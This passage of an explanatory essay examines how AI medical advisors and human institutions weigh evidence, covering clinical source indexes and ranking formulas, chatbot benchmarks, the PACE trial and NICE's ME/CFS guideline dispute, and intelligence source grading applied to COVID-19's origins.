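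OpenAI's descriptions cover the kinds of source it uses, but not who chooses the journals and guidelines, by what criteria, or what happens when a guideline conflicts with a newer trial. *ChatGPT for Healthcare*, an OpenAI help page, states that the system "automatically selects appropriate sources for each question". Hospital administrators can control who uses clinical search, connect their own policies and treatment protocols, and add a plugin for UpToDate, a reference work that many doctors use. The page describes no way for them to edit OpenAI's selection.

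A hospital can't necessarily avoid this by searching the wider web. According to OpenAI's *HIPAA eligible products and functionality*, general web searches also run on the company's own index in workspaces it sets up to meet US health privacy law.

Leaving a source out of an index is more drastic than ranking it last, because a low-ranked case report can still affect an answer when nothing better exists, as may happen with a rare disease like Rich Kaplan's. But a well-chosen index also keeps out many poor sources. Without a list of what OpenAI's index contains, it is hard for outsiders to judge whether it excludes too much or too little.

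Doctors have some influence on how OpenAI's models handle evidence. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) reports that hundreds of physicians from 60 countries have reviewed more than 700,000 responses, and that their feedback improves the models. It also reports that physicians rated 99.1% of responses safe in a test on patient records, and that more than 93% of responses had "good" or better accuracy for each of five connected data sources. These figures are useful, but they don't show whether the index holds the right studies or whether the model gives each study the right weight.

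### A fixed weight for each kind of study

Some academic prototypes have fully published formulas, so readers can see what a built-in ranking does. *Too much evidence, too little time* (Bâra and Oprea, 2026) describes SCEPTER, a system that turns a doctor's notes on a patient into recommendations. A language model proposes several hypotheses about the case, and the system searches PubMed, a database of medical papers, for each one. The language model then reads the abstracts of the relevant papers and extracts claims, such as "this drug reduces anxiety".

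The model gives every claim two scores between 0 and 1, one for relevance to the patient and one for the quality of the method. SCEPTER then multiplies the quality score by a fixed weight for the type of study:

| Type of study | Weight |
|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | 1.00 |
| Systematic review | 0.95 |
| Randomized trial | 0.90 |
| Cohort or other observational study | 0.70 |
| Case-control study | 0.60 |
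| Cross-sectional study (a survey at one point in time) | 0.55 |
| Case series (reports on several patients) | 0.40 |
| Case report (on one patient) | 0.35 |
| Opinion of an expert | 0.25 |
| Study of unclassified type | 0.60 |

An expert's opinion can get a final score of at most 0.25, even if the language model gives it a perfect quality score (1.00 × 0.25 = 0.25). A meta-analysis has a weight of 1.00, so even a shoddy one with a quality score of 0.30 ranks higher. A randomized trial needs a quality score of only 0.28 to beat any expert opinion (0.28 × 0.90 = 0.252). Study types that are close together in the table can overtake each other. For example, an excellent cohort study (1.00 × 0.70 = 0.70) beats a mediocre trial (0.70 × 0.90 = 0.63).

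Bâra and Oprea intended this ceiling. They worried that the language model would rate a well-written case report above a badly reported trial. This worry is reasonable, because the model receives only the abstract, and any abstract can be written confidently. But they still had to choose the weights, because the hierarchy they followed, from the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, sets only the order. Expert opinion could have had a weight of 0.10 or 0.34 and still ranked last.

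Relevance can make up for some of the penalty. SCEPTER combines the scores as

overall score = 0.4 × relevance + 0.4 × weighted quality + 0.2 × support

where support depends on how many relevant papers exist on the hypothesis, with extra credit for recent ones. Take the woman of 80 with weak kidneys who is considering spironolactone. Say that a kidney specialist's published opinion about patients just like her gets 0.95 for relevance and 1.00 for quality, and that the RALES trial gets 0.45 and 0.80. Both concern the same hypothesis, so support is equal and can be left out. The opinion scores 0.38 + 0.10 = 0.48 and the trial scores 0.18 + 0.29 = 0.47. The opinion wins narrowly, but it would lose if its relevance were 0.90.

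SCEPTER uses this overall score mainly for sorting and breaking ties. When choosing its main evidence, it drops a claim only if another is at least as good on relevance, quality and support, and better on at least one. It would therefore keep the specialist's opinion alongside RALES. Study type counts again at the last step, when SCEPTER labels a recommendation "strong" if at least two randomized trials or meta-analyses support it, "moderate" if the support is mostly observational, and "weak" if it rests mainly on case reports or expert opinion.

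GRADE lets raters raise the rating of observational evidence, as they would for smoking and lung cancer. In SCEPTER, a cohort study can lose points for poor quality but can never score above 0.70, however large the difference in risk it finds. Advice based on the studies of British doctors would get a "moderate" label at best. Two trials showing that a drug has a tiny benefit could earn a "strong" recommendation to take it, although a GRADE panel might well advise against the drug. GRADE has no fixed score for expert opinion, so raters grade the observations the expert is relying on.

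The table also has an odd loophole, because an unclassified study gets a weight of 0.60, more than twice the 0.25 for expert opinion. If the language model fails to recognize an opinion piece, the piece's ceiling rises to 0.60, so misclassifying a document can matter more than its content.

To avoid counting the same finding twice, SCEPTER merges claims with nearly identical wording and keeps a list of the papers behind them. But similar wording doesn't reliably show whether claims come from the same study. Two separate trials may report the same result in the same words, and two articles about a single trial may describe it quite differently. SCEPTER handles disagreement better, because it shows conflicting claims to the doctor instead of averaging them.

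In a test on 150 cases, SCEPTER cut an average of 576 papers down to 53, then to seven main claims and three recommendations. Condensing the literature this much is valuable to a busy doctor, but these numbers don't measure whether the recommendations were right.

### Keeping the source apart from the certainty

Sources can be ranked in tiers instead of by a single number. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, built a test called Med Evidence Bench with help from 14 clinicians at seven Chinese hospitals. They supported its marking criteria with about 40,000 documents and sorted the sources into three tiers. Tier A holds current evidence-based guidelines and regulators' safety documents. Tier B holds peer-reviewed consensus statements from professional groups, and tier C holds textbooks and hospitals' validated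 procedures.

The database stores the tier, the certainty of the evidence and the strength of the recommendation as three separate fields, and it doesn't infer one from another. If a national guideline suggested a treatment conditionally because the evidence was poor, the record would read "tier A, low certainty, conditional". A doctor could then see that the source is authoritative but the evidence is weak and the recommendation tentative, which a single letter or score would obscure. The clinicians also matched the wording of the criteria to the certainty of the evidence, so "suggestive of" a disease and "diagnostic of" it count as different claims.

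These tiers rank documents by who issued them and how, and they don't include individual new trials. That suits a test, which needs settled answers. An AI advisor that used the same tiers might be slow to react when a trial overturned accepted practice, as happened with the heart-rhythm drugs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated the tiers as a grading system. Most of the documents are Chinese, and an answer that relied on equivalent international guidance may have lost marks.

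### Specialised products against general models

In June 2026, a team at NYU Langone, a hospital system in New York, published a study in *Nature Medicine* that found general chatbots gave better medical answers than products that search only clinical sources. The study compared two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and included Google's AI Overview for reference. According to CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study*, the three general models beat both clinical products on every test.

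The first of three tests used 500 questions from MedQA, which are in the style of medical licensing exams. The second used 500 items from HealthBench, which measures how well answers meet doctors' expectations. In the third, 12 practising US clinicians rated answers to 100 real questions without knowing which system had produced them. They gave 1,800 ratings, or three per answer if they rated all six systems. They judged clinical correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

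OpenEvidence asked the journal to retract the paper, alleging an undisclosed conflict of interest and "irredeemable methodological flaws", according to JMIR, a publisher of digital health journals. The company has an interest in the outcome, but the study has limits whatever its authors' motives. OpenAI created HealthBench and makes one of the winning models. The 100 real questions came from physicians using a general-purpose model at NYU, according to iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models*. People tend to ask a tool questions they think it answers well, so this choice may have favoured the general models.

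In another 2026 study, by Feng and colleagues, doctors graded answers to real questions in their own specialties, and a specialised clinical tool came first. iatroX points out that the questions came from users of that kind of tool. The results of each study therefore favoured the kind of product whose users had supplied the questions. Both results could be correct for the questions used.

The *Nature Medicine* study is good evidence that restricting a product to clinical sources does not guarantee better answers. It is much weaker evidence about whether the restriction helps or hurts, because the products also differed in their underlying models and instructions, and a stronger model could have made up for worse sources. To find out, researchers would need to give one model the same questions with and without a curated index, and ask clinicians to rate whether each answer was correct and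 whether it conveyed the strength of the evidence. The study also came out a month before EvidenceGrade, so it doesn't show whether the letter grades are useful.

Its exam results quickly became outdated. In September, OpenEvidence announced a model called Darwin that scored 100% on MedQA (Bruce, 2026, *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*). OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2 with several newer models. When the leading systems score close to 100% on a test, their scores no longer show much about how they differ.

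Med Evidence Bench shows the same problem and suggests that the remaining differences between systems lie mainly in how they handle cases. Zhao and colleagues tested ten systems, all of which answered at least 311 of 319 questions about guidelines correctly. The systems scored between 29% and 66% on short case descriptions that supplied all the necessary facts, and between 18% and 45% on real laboratory reports, where they had to work out the problem themselves. OpenEvidence came first on the laboratory reports but seventh on the short cases.

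The systems lost some of those points for missing citations, because the marking scheme often required them to name a supporting guideline although the prompt had only asked them to interpret the case. But they also earned only 37% of the points for applying evidence to the patient, which meant judging whether a rule fitted the case and what followed from it. Doctors also find this hard to judge. When three physicians marked a sample of the answers, they agreed least about whether a system had applied the evidence correctly. Each physician's agreement with the others was between 0.48 and 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

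## Patients against trials: the chronic fatigue syndrome guideline

Applying evidence to a patient is even harder when patients' accounts conflict with trial results about whether a treatment helps, as happened with chronic fatigue syndrome, also known as myalgic encephalomyelitis (ME/CFS). This disabling illness has no known cause, and its symptoms include severe fatigue, unrefreshing sleep and trouble concentrating. Even slight exertion can make the symptoms worse, an effect doctors call post-exertional malaise. There is no diagnostic test, so doctors rely heavily on what patients tell them. Patients' accounts are a form of experiential knowledge, meaning what people know from living through something, and they rank at the bottom of evidence pyramids.

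The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England. In 2007, it recommended two treatments for people with mild or moderate chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS). In graded exercise therapy, a therapist helps the patient find a manageable level of activity and then gradually raises it. Cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) for ME/CFS aimed to change patients' fears about activity and encouraged them to do more. Both treatments drew on the theory that patients stay ill partly because they avoid activity. Many patients rejected this theory, and some reported in surveys by patient organisations that the treatments had harmed them.

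### The PACE trial

The trials behind the 2007 recommendation were small, so British researchers ran a much larger one, called PACE. Patients had some say in its design. According to *The planning, implementation and publication of a complex intervention trial*, the chief executive of the charity Action for ME sat on the trial's management committee. The researchers also added a group that learned pacing, which means staying within the limits of one's energy, because the charity's members had rated it the most helpful approach.

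The researchers randomly assigned 641 patients at six clinics to four groups. Everyone saw a specialist doctor, and three of the groups also had up to 15 sessions of pacing, CBT or graded exercise. After a year, patients rated their fatigue from 0 to 33 and their physical function from 0 to 100. White, Goldsmith and colleagues (2011), in *Comparison of adaptive pacing therapy, cognitive behaviour therapy, graded exercise therapy*, reported these results:

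| Result after a year | Specialist care alone | With pacing | With CBT | With graded exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue, compared with specialist care alone | – | 0.7 points lower | 3.4 points lower | 3.2 points lower |
| Physical function, compared with specialist care alone | – | 3.4 points lower | 7.1 points higher | 9.4 points higher |
| Share who improved on both | 45% | 42% | 59% | 61% |

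The differences for pacing were small enough to be due to chance. The researchers counted a difference of 2 points on fatigue or 8 points on function as useful, so CBT fell slightly short on function. They concluded that CBT and graded exercise were safe and moderately effective.

Patients knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own results, so their expectations could have influenced the ratings. White and colleagues made the good counterargument that, before treatment, patients were about as confident in pacing as in graded exercise and more confident in pacing than in CBT, yet pacing did no better than specialist care alone.

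In *Rethinking the treatment of chronic fatigue syndrome* (2018), Wilshire, Kindlon and colleagues pointed out that patients' expectations could have changed during treatment. The manual for graded exercise patients described the therapy as "one of the most effective therapy strategies currently known", and the CBT manual contained a similar claim. Patients in the other groups read nothing like this. CBT also taught people to focus less on their symptoms, which might lower their fatigue ratings even if their health stayed the same.

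Measures that depend less on patients' own ratings showed little benefit. After a year, the graded exercise group walked about 30 metres further in six minutes than the group given specialist care alone, but more than a quarter of each group did not complete the test. Wilshire and colleagues found no significant differences in fitness, days lost from work or disability benefits. These measures have problems too, since returning to work also depends on the job market. But if patients had become much more active, their fitness would probably have improved somewhat.

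### A lower bar for recovery

The PACE trial's protocol, published in 2007, defined recovery. *Recovery from chronic fatigue syndrome after treatments given in the PACE trial* (White, Goldsmith and colleagues, 2013) reported how many patients had recovered, but used a looser definition. Wilshire and colleagues later used trial data released under freedom of information law to apply the original definition as closely as they could.

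| | Original protocol | 2013 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Physical function | At least 85 out of 100 | At least 60 out of 100 |
| Fatigue | At most 3 of 11 items worse than before the illness | A score of 18 or less out of 33 |
| Overall health, rated by the patient | "Very much better" | "Much better" or "very much better" |
| Recovered with CBT | 7% | 22% |
| Recovered with graded exercise | 4% | 22% |
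| Recovered with specialist care alone | 3% | 7% |

Both definitions also required that patients no longer met the criteria for the illness, but the 2013 version was easier to satisfy. To join the trial, patients needed a physical function score of 65 or less. Someone could enter with 65, drop to 60 and still pass the new threshold for function. To meet the full definition, they would also have to say that their overall health was much better.

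White and colleagues argued that a threshold of 85 would exclude about half of working-age adults. They took the average score in a sample of English adults, 84, and subtracted one standard deviation (24 points) to get a threshold of 60. But an average of 84 does not mean that half of people score below 85, because a minority of very ill people can pull the average down. A score of 60 is also hard to reconcile with what most people mean by recovery, since people with a mild form of heart failure average 57, as Wilshire and colleagues noted.

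The original protocol also set a stricter standard for improvement. 20% of CBT patients, 21% of graded exercise patients and 10% of those with specialist care alone met it. Researchers who make several comparisons are more likely to get a false positive, so they usually demand stronger evidence from each one. When Wilshire and colleagues corrected for six comparisons, neither therapy's advantage was statistically significant. Sharpe, Goldsmith and Chalder (2019) replied in *The PACE trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome* that correcting for two would be more appropriate, and both advantages are significant with that correction. Whichever correction is used, about one more patient in ten reported a substantial improvement with either therapy than with specialist care alone.

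The two sides also disagree about what a protocol is for. Wilshire and Kindlon (2019), in *Response*, treat it as a contract and say the PACE researchers treat it as a preliminary plan. The researchers say they made the changes before analysing the data, which makes it less likely that they picked thresholds to get a particular result. But in an unblinded trial, staff may already have some idea how patients are doing. The researchers could have avoided much of the dispute by publishing both sets of results together in 2013.

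About two and a half years after patients joined, the groups no longer differed. Sharpe and colleagues attribute this to the many patients in the other groups who had CBT or graded exercise after the trial ended. Wilshire and colleagues looked only at patients who had no further therapy and still found no difference. Excluding the others weakens that analysis, because the patients who sought more treatment had been doing worse, so the remaining groups were no longer random. PACE is good evidence that patients given these therapies reported modest benefits after a year, but it doesn't show that the benefits lasted.

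### Surveys of harm

The surveys gave a very different picture of graded exercise. *NICE guideline on ME/CFS* (Barry, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which up to 74% of patients reported harm from it. In interviews, some patients said they got worse after each session, and others described a longer decline as they tried to keep going.

The main weakness of such surveys is that people choose whether to answer. Suppose 1,000 people try graded exercise and 200 of them get worse. If 60% of those 200 answer a survey, but only 5% of the other 800 do, the respondents will be 120 people who got worse and 40 who did not. The survey will show a harm rate of 75%, although the true rate is 20%. These response rates are invented, but people who feel that a treatment injured them have an obvious reason to answer. Surveys that patient organisations run among their members may also miss most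 patients, since only 16% of the people in PACE belonged to an ME group.

The trials found much less harm. In PACE, no more than 9% of any group rated their overall health as much worse after a year. Serious medical events were more common with graded exercise than with specialist care alone (8% against 4%), but independent doctors attributed very few of them to the treatment. A meta-analysis of ten trials found that people given graded exercise were no more likely to withdraw from treatment or report worse health, although more of them dropped out of follow-up (11% against 7%). If some dropped out because they had relapsed, the trials would have missed part of the harm.

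PACE also excluded people too ill to attend hospital, and its therapists had manuals and regular supervision. Sharpe and colleagues suggest that therapists elsewhere may have increased activity too quickly. If so, the trial's results and the patients' reports could both be accurate, because they concern different treatments. The surveys are good evidence that some people got worse during graded exercise, but poor evidence of how many did.

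### How NICE's committee judged the evidence

NICE announced in 2017 that it would review its guideline, after patient and professional groups raised questions about the evidence and how best to treat the illness. The new committee included both clinicians and people with experience of it. The committee's membership was controversial from the start. NICE received more than 1,700 concerns about impartiality, reviewed the appointments and concluded that they were appropriate (NICE, 2021).

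The committee considered 55 randomized studies of treatments other than drugs, along with interviews and other accounts from patients. Using GRADE, it rated the trial evidence on graded exercise and CBT as low or very low certainty. One reason was risk of bias, since patients knew which treatment they were getting and rated their own fatigue. Another was indirectness, because many trials did not require participants to have post-exertional malaise, which the committee considered essential to the diagnosis.

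White, Abbey and colleagues (2023), in *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence*, objected to both reasons. They argued that fatigue and post-exertional malaise are both subjective by definition, so the committee was inconsistent to distrust one and require the other. But people can use a subjective symptom to make a diagnosis and still worry that a therapist's encouragement will change how patients rate it. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Wilshire and colleagues cite an analysis in which patients who knew their treatment rated their improvement substantially higher than patients who did not. White and colleagues cite a study of 142 meta-analyses suggesting that researchers have exaggerated the problem.

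The objection about indirectness is stronger. In eight trials of CBT, about 85% of participants had post-exertional malaise, and PACE's results were similar among the 329 participants who met a definition of ME that required fatigue after exertion. Barry and colleagues reply that broad definitions can include people who are merely tired. They cite a study in which 85% of people who met the Oxford criteria, which PACE used, were healthy people with mild fatigue. That figure is probably a poor guide to PACE's participants, who had been referred to specialist clinics and had substantial disability.

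NICE's *Evidence reviews for the non-pharmacological management of ME/CFS* (2021) explains that the committee also used results from the longest follow-up available. For PACE, it used the comparison at two and a half years instead of the one at twelve months. Barry and colleagues say that NICE chose this rule before examining the evidence, and that long-term results matter more in a long-term illness. White and colleagues respond that 44% of participants had taken further therapy by then, so the comparison no longer showed what the original treatments did. The committee could have graded the results at both times, which would have shown readers an early benefit and that nobody knew whether it lasted.

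The evidence of harm was also weak, and Barry and colleagues call it "methodologically low-quality". The committee had to weigh a small, uncertain benefit against a harm of unknown frequency that some patients described as devastating. NICE's *Rationale and impact* says that the committee considered harms reported in trials and interviews alongside its members' own experience. The committee decided that clinicians should not offer any programme that uses fixed increases in activity or assumes patients are ill because they are unfit. Clinicians could still offer CBT to help people manage symptoms, but not as a cure.

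White and colleagues say the committee "inverted the usual evidence hierarchy" by putting surveys and interviews above trials. This is partly right, because on harm the committee gave patients' accounts more weight than the trials' figures. But the committee didn't need to believe the accounts were more reliable overall, because even a small chance of lasting disability may outweigh a modest improvement in fatigue.

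The committee was less cautious about the alternative, energy management, in which patients plan activity to avoid making their symptoms worse. It recommended this mainly on the basis of its members' experience. The closest treatment tested in a large trial was the pacing in PACE, which did not improve on specialist care alone. Barry and colleagues acknowledge the lack of evidence but say there is no sign of harm. That is a reasonable defence of letting patients try energy management, but it doesn't show that the approach works.

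### The pause and the objections

NICE planned to publish the guideline on 18 August 2021 but paused it shortly beforehand, saying that the guideline could not work as intended unless the professionals who had to implement it supported it. *Turning a Corner in ME/CFS Research* objected that NICE's procedures did not provide for such a late withdrawal. Three clinicians had resigned from the committee. NICE held further talks with medical and patient groups and published the guideline in October.

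Seven medical bodies, including the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), then signed RCGP's *Joint statement in response to NICE guidance on ME/CFS*. They said NICE's definition of graded exercise did not match the personalised programmes that the health service was offering under that name. They said these programmes had helped many patients and should continue, but agreed to stop using the name "graded exercise".

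This part of the dispute is about what therapists did. White and colleagues quote trial instructions for patients to increase activity only once the current level felt manageable. Barry and colleagues quote PACE's manual for therapists, which suggested adding 20% to the duration of exercise and included the message "hurt does not equal harm" for patients whose symptoms got worse. A programme can follow a fixed schedule of increases and still let patients delay the next one, so both descriptions may be accurate. NICE still permits personalised exercise programmes if a specialist physiotherapist oversees them, which narrows the practical disagreement.

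Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Peter White, the lead author of the 2023 critique, also led the PACE trial, and several of his co-authors had worked on it. According to the declarations for NICE's reply, Barry chaired the guideline committee, another author was its vice-chair and the other two worked for NICE.

Other reviewers have reached different conclusions from similar evidence. Vink and Vink-Niese (2023) say that a draft report from Germany's Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care recommended both therapies for mild and moderate ME/CFS, based on two trials of each. They strongly criticise the report in *The Draft Report by the Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Healthcare*. Barry and colleagues say the German institute defined the illness in much the same way as NICE, so the definition alone can't explain the difference.

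### Cochrane's exercise review

Cochrane's review *Exercise as treatment for adults with chronic fatigue syndrome* has also remained in dispute. It says that people who have exercise therapy "probably have less fatigue" at the end of treatment, but that the long-term benefits and the risk of serious harm are uncertain. In Cochrane's standard wording, "probably" indicates moderate certainty. Barry and colleagues describe NICE's low ratings as consistent with this review, but the ratings are inconsistent with it on fatigue at the end of treatment.

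When Cochrane published the current version of its exercise therapy review in 2019, it promised an update and appointed an advisory group that included patients. That version includes only studies found by searches up to May 2014. Cochrane cancelled the update in December 2024. Its *Update on ‘Exercise therapy for chronic fatigue syndrome’* gives the reasons as too little new research and a lack of resources. The advisory group learned of the cancellation from an unsigned email, according to Rheumatology Republic's *Cochrane cancels chronic fatigue review five years in*.

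Retraction Watch's *Thousands demand withdrawal of review article recommending exercise therapy* (2025) reports that the cancellation renewed calls for Cochrane to withdraw the review. Tuller (2025), a co-author of the PACE reanalysis, was among those who requested withdrawal, and argued that the review could lead patients to exercise and relapse. Cochrane has left the review online with a note giving the date of the searches.

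A newer meta-analysis, *The efficacy of exercise in patients with myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome* (Zhao, Gou and Zhang, 2026), is more favourable to exercise. It included 17 trials with 1,944 participants, found in a search up to December 2025. On average, exercise significantly reduced fatigue. More trials make it less likely that the result is due to chance, but patients always know whether they are exercising. If that knowledge biases their ratings, pooling the trials will not remove the bias.

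An AI advisor that searches for graded exercise could easily find both Cochrane's finding that it probably reduces fatigue at the end of treatment and NICE's advice not to offer it. These statements are compatible, because Cochrane's is about the effect on fatigue and NICE's is about what clinicians should do given possible harms. An advisor that ranked one source above the other would leave out something the patient needs to know.

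### What patients know

Arguments about experiential knowledge often conflate three claims: that patients know what they feel, that they know what caused it, and that they should choose which outcomes count. The ME/CFS dispute supports some of these claims more than others.

Both sides rely on the claim that patients know what they feel. Doctors use patients' descriptions to diagnose the illness, and PACE used patients' ratings as its main results. But many critics of PACE discount ratings of improvement while accepting reports of harm, and its defenders tend to do the opposite. Someone can describe their symptoms honestly and still be influenced by what a therapist or other patients have led them to expect. This is a reason to look for other evidence as well, such as walking tests or activity monitors, whether patients report improvement or harm.

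Patients' accounts are weaker evidence about causes. ME/CFS fluctuates, so a person who relapses or recovers during an exercise programme can't tell what would have happened without it. In PACE, 45% of the patients who had specialist care alone improved by the looser definition, so many of those who improved with graded exercise would probably have done so anyway. Comparing groups is the best way to find out whether a treatment made a difference, and trials do it better than surveys.

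A repeated pattern is stronger evidence than a single relapse. If someone gets worse each time they increase their activity and better each time they rest, they have good reason to suspect the activity. But neither this pattern nor a successful trial shows what causes the illness. The PACE researchers wrote that the benefits of behavioural treatment did not imply a psychological cause.

The dispute most strongly supports the claim that patients should choose which outcomes count. No statistical method can determine whether a physical function score of 60 is a recovery, or whether a slight reduction in fatigue is worth a risk of long-term relapse, because the answers depend on what makes a patient's life better. GRADE already gives patients' values a role in these judgments. But choosing the outcomes does not give patients authority over how certain the evidence is. They should also choose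 before the results are in, for the same reason that researchers should.

Patients also disagree with each other. Some say CBT or exercise helped them, and White and colleagues want NICE to convene a new panel that includes people who have recovered as well as people who are still ill. A guideline committee has to make one recommendation for everybody, but an AI advisor talking to one person can ask how ill they are, what happened when they last tried to do more, and how much risk of relapse they would accept.

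## Intelligence analysis and the origin of COVID-19

Both sides in the ME/CFS dispute could assume that patients were describing their symptoms honestly, but intelligence analysts can't assume that their sources are honest. An informant may invent a story for money or asylum, and a foreign government may plant a false document where it expects spies to find it. Analysts also work from fragments, such as half of a phone call, and usually can't publish their evidence for others to check. Their methods matter for AI advisors because people ask about subjects on which both spies and scientists have evidence, such as the origin of COVID-19.

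### Grading sources and reports

Around the start of the Second World War, British naval intelligence devised a letter-and-number code for grading reports, and NATO countries still use versions of it. The letter rates the source's reliability, meaning how often the source has been right before. The number rates the credibility of the particular report, mainly by how well it fits with other information.

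| Letter | Source | Number | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability unknown | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

A B4 report comes from a usually reliable source but fits badly with what analysts know from elsewhere. F and 6 mean that analysts have no basis for a judgement, as with a new informant, so they are not the worst ratings.

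An enemy can deliberately earn a good letter grade for reliability. During the Second World War, the British double agent Juan Pujol sent the Germans much accurate but harmless information. They came to trust him, and in June 1944 he helped convince them that the Normandy landings were a diversion.

A good number can mislead too, because a claim may look confirmed when all the reports come from one person. In 1999, an Iraqi engineer, later code-named Curveball, sought asylum in Germany and told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in trucks. The Germans passed his account to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out about a hundred reports based on it. An analyst who had traced those reports back to him would have counted them as one. CIA officers did not question Curveball themselves until 2004. By then, US agencies had stated with high confidence that Iraq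 was continuing its biological weapons programme, Colin Powell had described the trucks to the UN Security Council, and the United States had invaded Iraq. A presidential commission found in 2005 that nearly all the intelligence about the trucks came from Curveball, who later admitted making the story up.

In practice, people tend to merge the code's two scales. When researchers for the US Army examined ratings from a field exercise in the 1960s, most reports had a matching letter and number, such as B2. David Mandel and colleagues (2023) showed professional analysts every combination of letter and number and asked how likely each report was to be accurate. The more the two ratings conflicted, the less the analysts agreed with each other, and the less consistent they were when they rated the same item again. The code therefore worked worst for reports with conflicting ratings, such as B5,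 where a second scale is most useful. The experiments were small, with 25 and 27 analysts, who saw only the ratings, not the reports.

### Probability and confidence

Analysts also have to tell policymakers how sure they are. In 1951, the CIA's Sherman Kent found that colleagues who had agreed to call a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility" had meant anything from 20% to 80%. The current US standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), tries to prevent this by giving each phrase a range. The 2015 version sets these:

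| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

ICD 203 sets nine tradecraft rules. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, distinguish information from assumptions and consider alternative explanations. They must also argue logically, explain any change from earlier judgements, address what matters to the reader, aim for accuracy and use visuals where they help.

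The directive separates probability from analytic confidence, which is the quality of the basis for a judgement. Suppose one person draws five balls from a large bag and gets three red ones, while another draws 500 and gets 300 red ones. Both estimate that 60% of the balls are red. If each then draws ten white balls, the first person's estimate falls to 20% and the second person's to 59%. Low confidence means that a little new evidence could change the judgement a lot, as it changed the first person's estimate, but not that the judgement is probably wrong.

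Analytic confidence resembles certainty of evidence in GRADE, but GRADE requires raters to justify raising or lowering a rating. US agencies usually state confidence as high, moderate or low, with only general definitions. One agency's "moderate" may therefore rest on much the same evidence as another's "low".

To avoid confusion, ICD 203 tells analysts not to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence. Agencies have often done so when discussing COVID-19, and a hurried reader can easily take "likely, with low confidence" to mean "not very likely".

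### Comparing hypotheses

Richard Heuer, a CIA veteran, developed a method called the analysis of competing hypotheses. Analysts list all the plausible explanations and all the evidence, then mark in a grid whether each item is consistent with each explanation. They look mainly for evidence against each explanation and favour the one with the least. Evidence that fits every explanation equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not influence the choice, however striking it looks.

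The reasoning is sound, but trials have found little or no benefit from the method. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) compared analysts who had just trained in it with colleagues from the same cohort who used no particular method. The trained group was better at judging which information was useful, but the untrained group's probabilities were slightly more accurate. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) found that trained analysts skipped some of the steps, and found mixed evidence on whether the method reduced bias. These analysts were new to the method and had a short, artificial task, so longer practice might help. Arithmetic helped much more in the 2018 study. The researchers adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up properly, then averaged them across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%.

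US agencies used the method on COVID-19 in June 2021, in a two-day exercise during a 90-day review ordered by President Biden. The Intelligence Community's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* reports in an annex that most of the reporting was consistent with both a natural origin and a laboratory incident, and that the analysts judged the rest not credible. The declassified text does not describe the rejected reports, so outsiders can't tell whether analysts rejected them for good reasons or because they didn't fit.

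### What the US agencies concluded

The agencies agreed in 2021 that the virus was not a biological weapon, and most thought, with low confidence, that it had not been genetically engineered. They disagreed about whether the first human infection came from everyday contact with an animal or from a laboratory-associated incident. Such an incident would include a researcher catching a natural virus while collecting samples from bats. The laboratory usually named is the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses in the city where the first known outbreak occurred.

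| Date | Natural origin | Laboratory-associated incident | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, low confidence | One agency, moderate confidence | Three agencies |
| June 2023 | Four agencies and the council | The FBI and the Department of Energy | The CIA and one other agency |
| January 2025 | Four agencies and the council | The FBI, the Department of Energy and the CIA (low confidence) | Probably one agency |

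The agencies share much of their reporting, so these positions are not independent. The National Intelligence Council also coordinates the joint assessments that list its position separately.

The analysts who favoured a natural origin pointed out that earlier coronavirus outbreaks had come from animals, and that far more hunters, farmers and traders than scientists come into contact with wildlife. Both points are mainly reasons to start with a higher probability for a natural origin. The analysts also gave weight to signs that Chinese officials had not known about the virus before the outbreak. But according to the same assessment, officials would probably not have known at first about a laboratory incident either, so this evidence doesn't distinguish between the hypotheses very well.

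Analysts on the other side stressed that the institute did risky work, sometimes with poor safety precautions, and that its researchers brought samples to Wuhan from distant places. The bats carrying the virus's closest relatives known at the time lived in Yunnan, a province far to the southwest. This shows how a laboratory incident could have happened, but not that one did. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* describes a similar assessment by an American national laboratory, which found that the institute had the capabilities needed for a leak but did not conclude that one occurred.

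Congress then required the agencies to declassify what they knew about the institute. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the agencies, published this information in June 2023. ODNI (2023) reported no indication that the institute held the virus or a close ancestor before the pandemic. The closest relative known to be in its collection was 96.2% similar to the virus, and a direct ancestor would probably be more than 99% similar. Several researchers had been ill in autumn 2019, but ODNI judged that this supported neither hypothesis, because their symptoms could have had many causes and some did not fit COVID-19.

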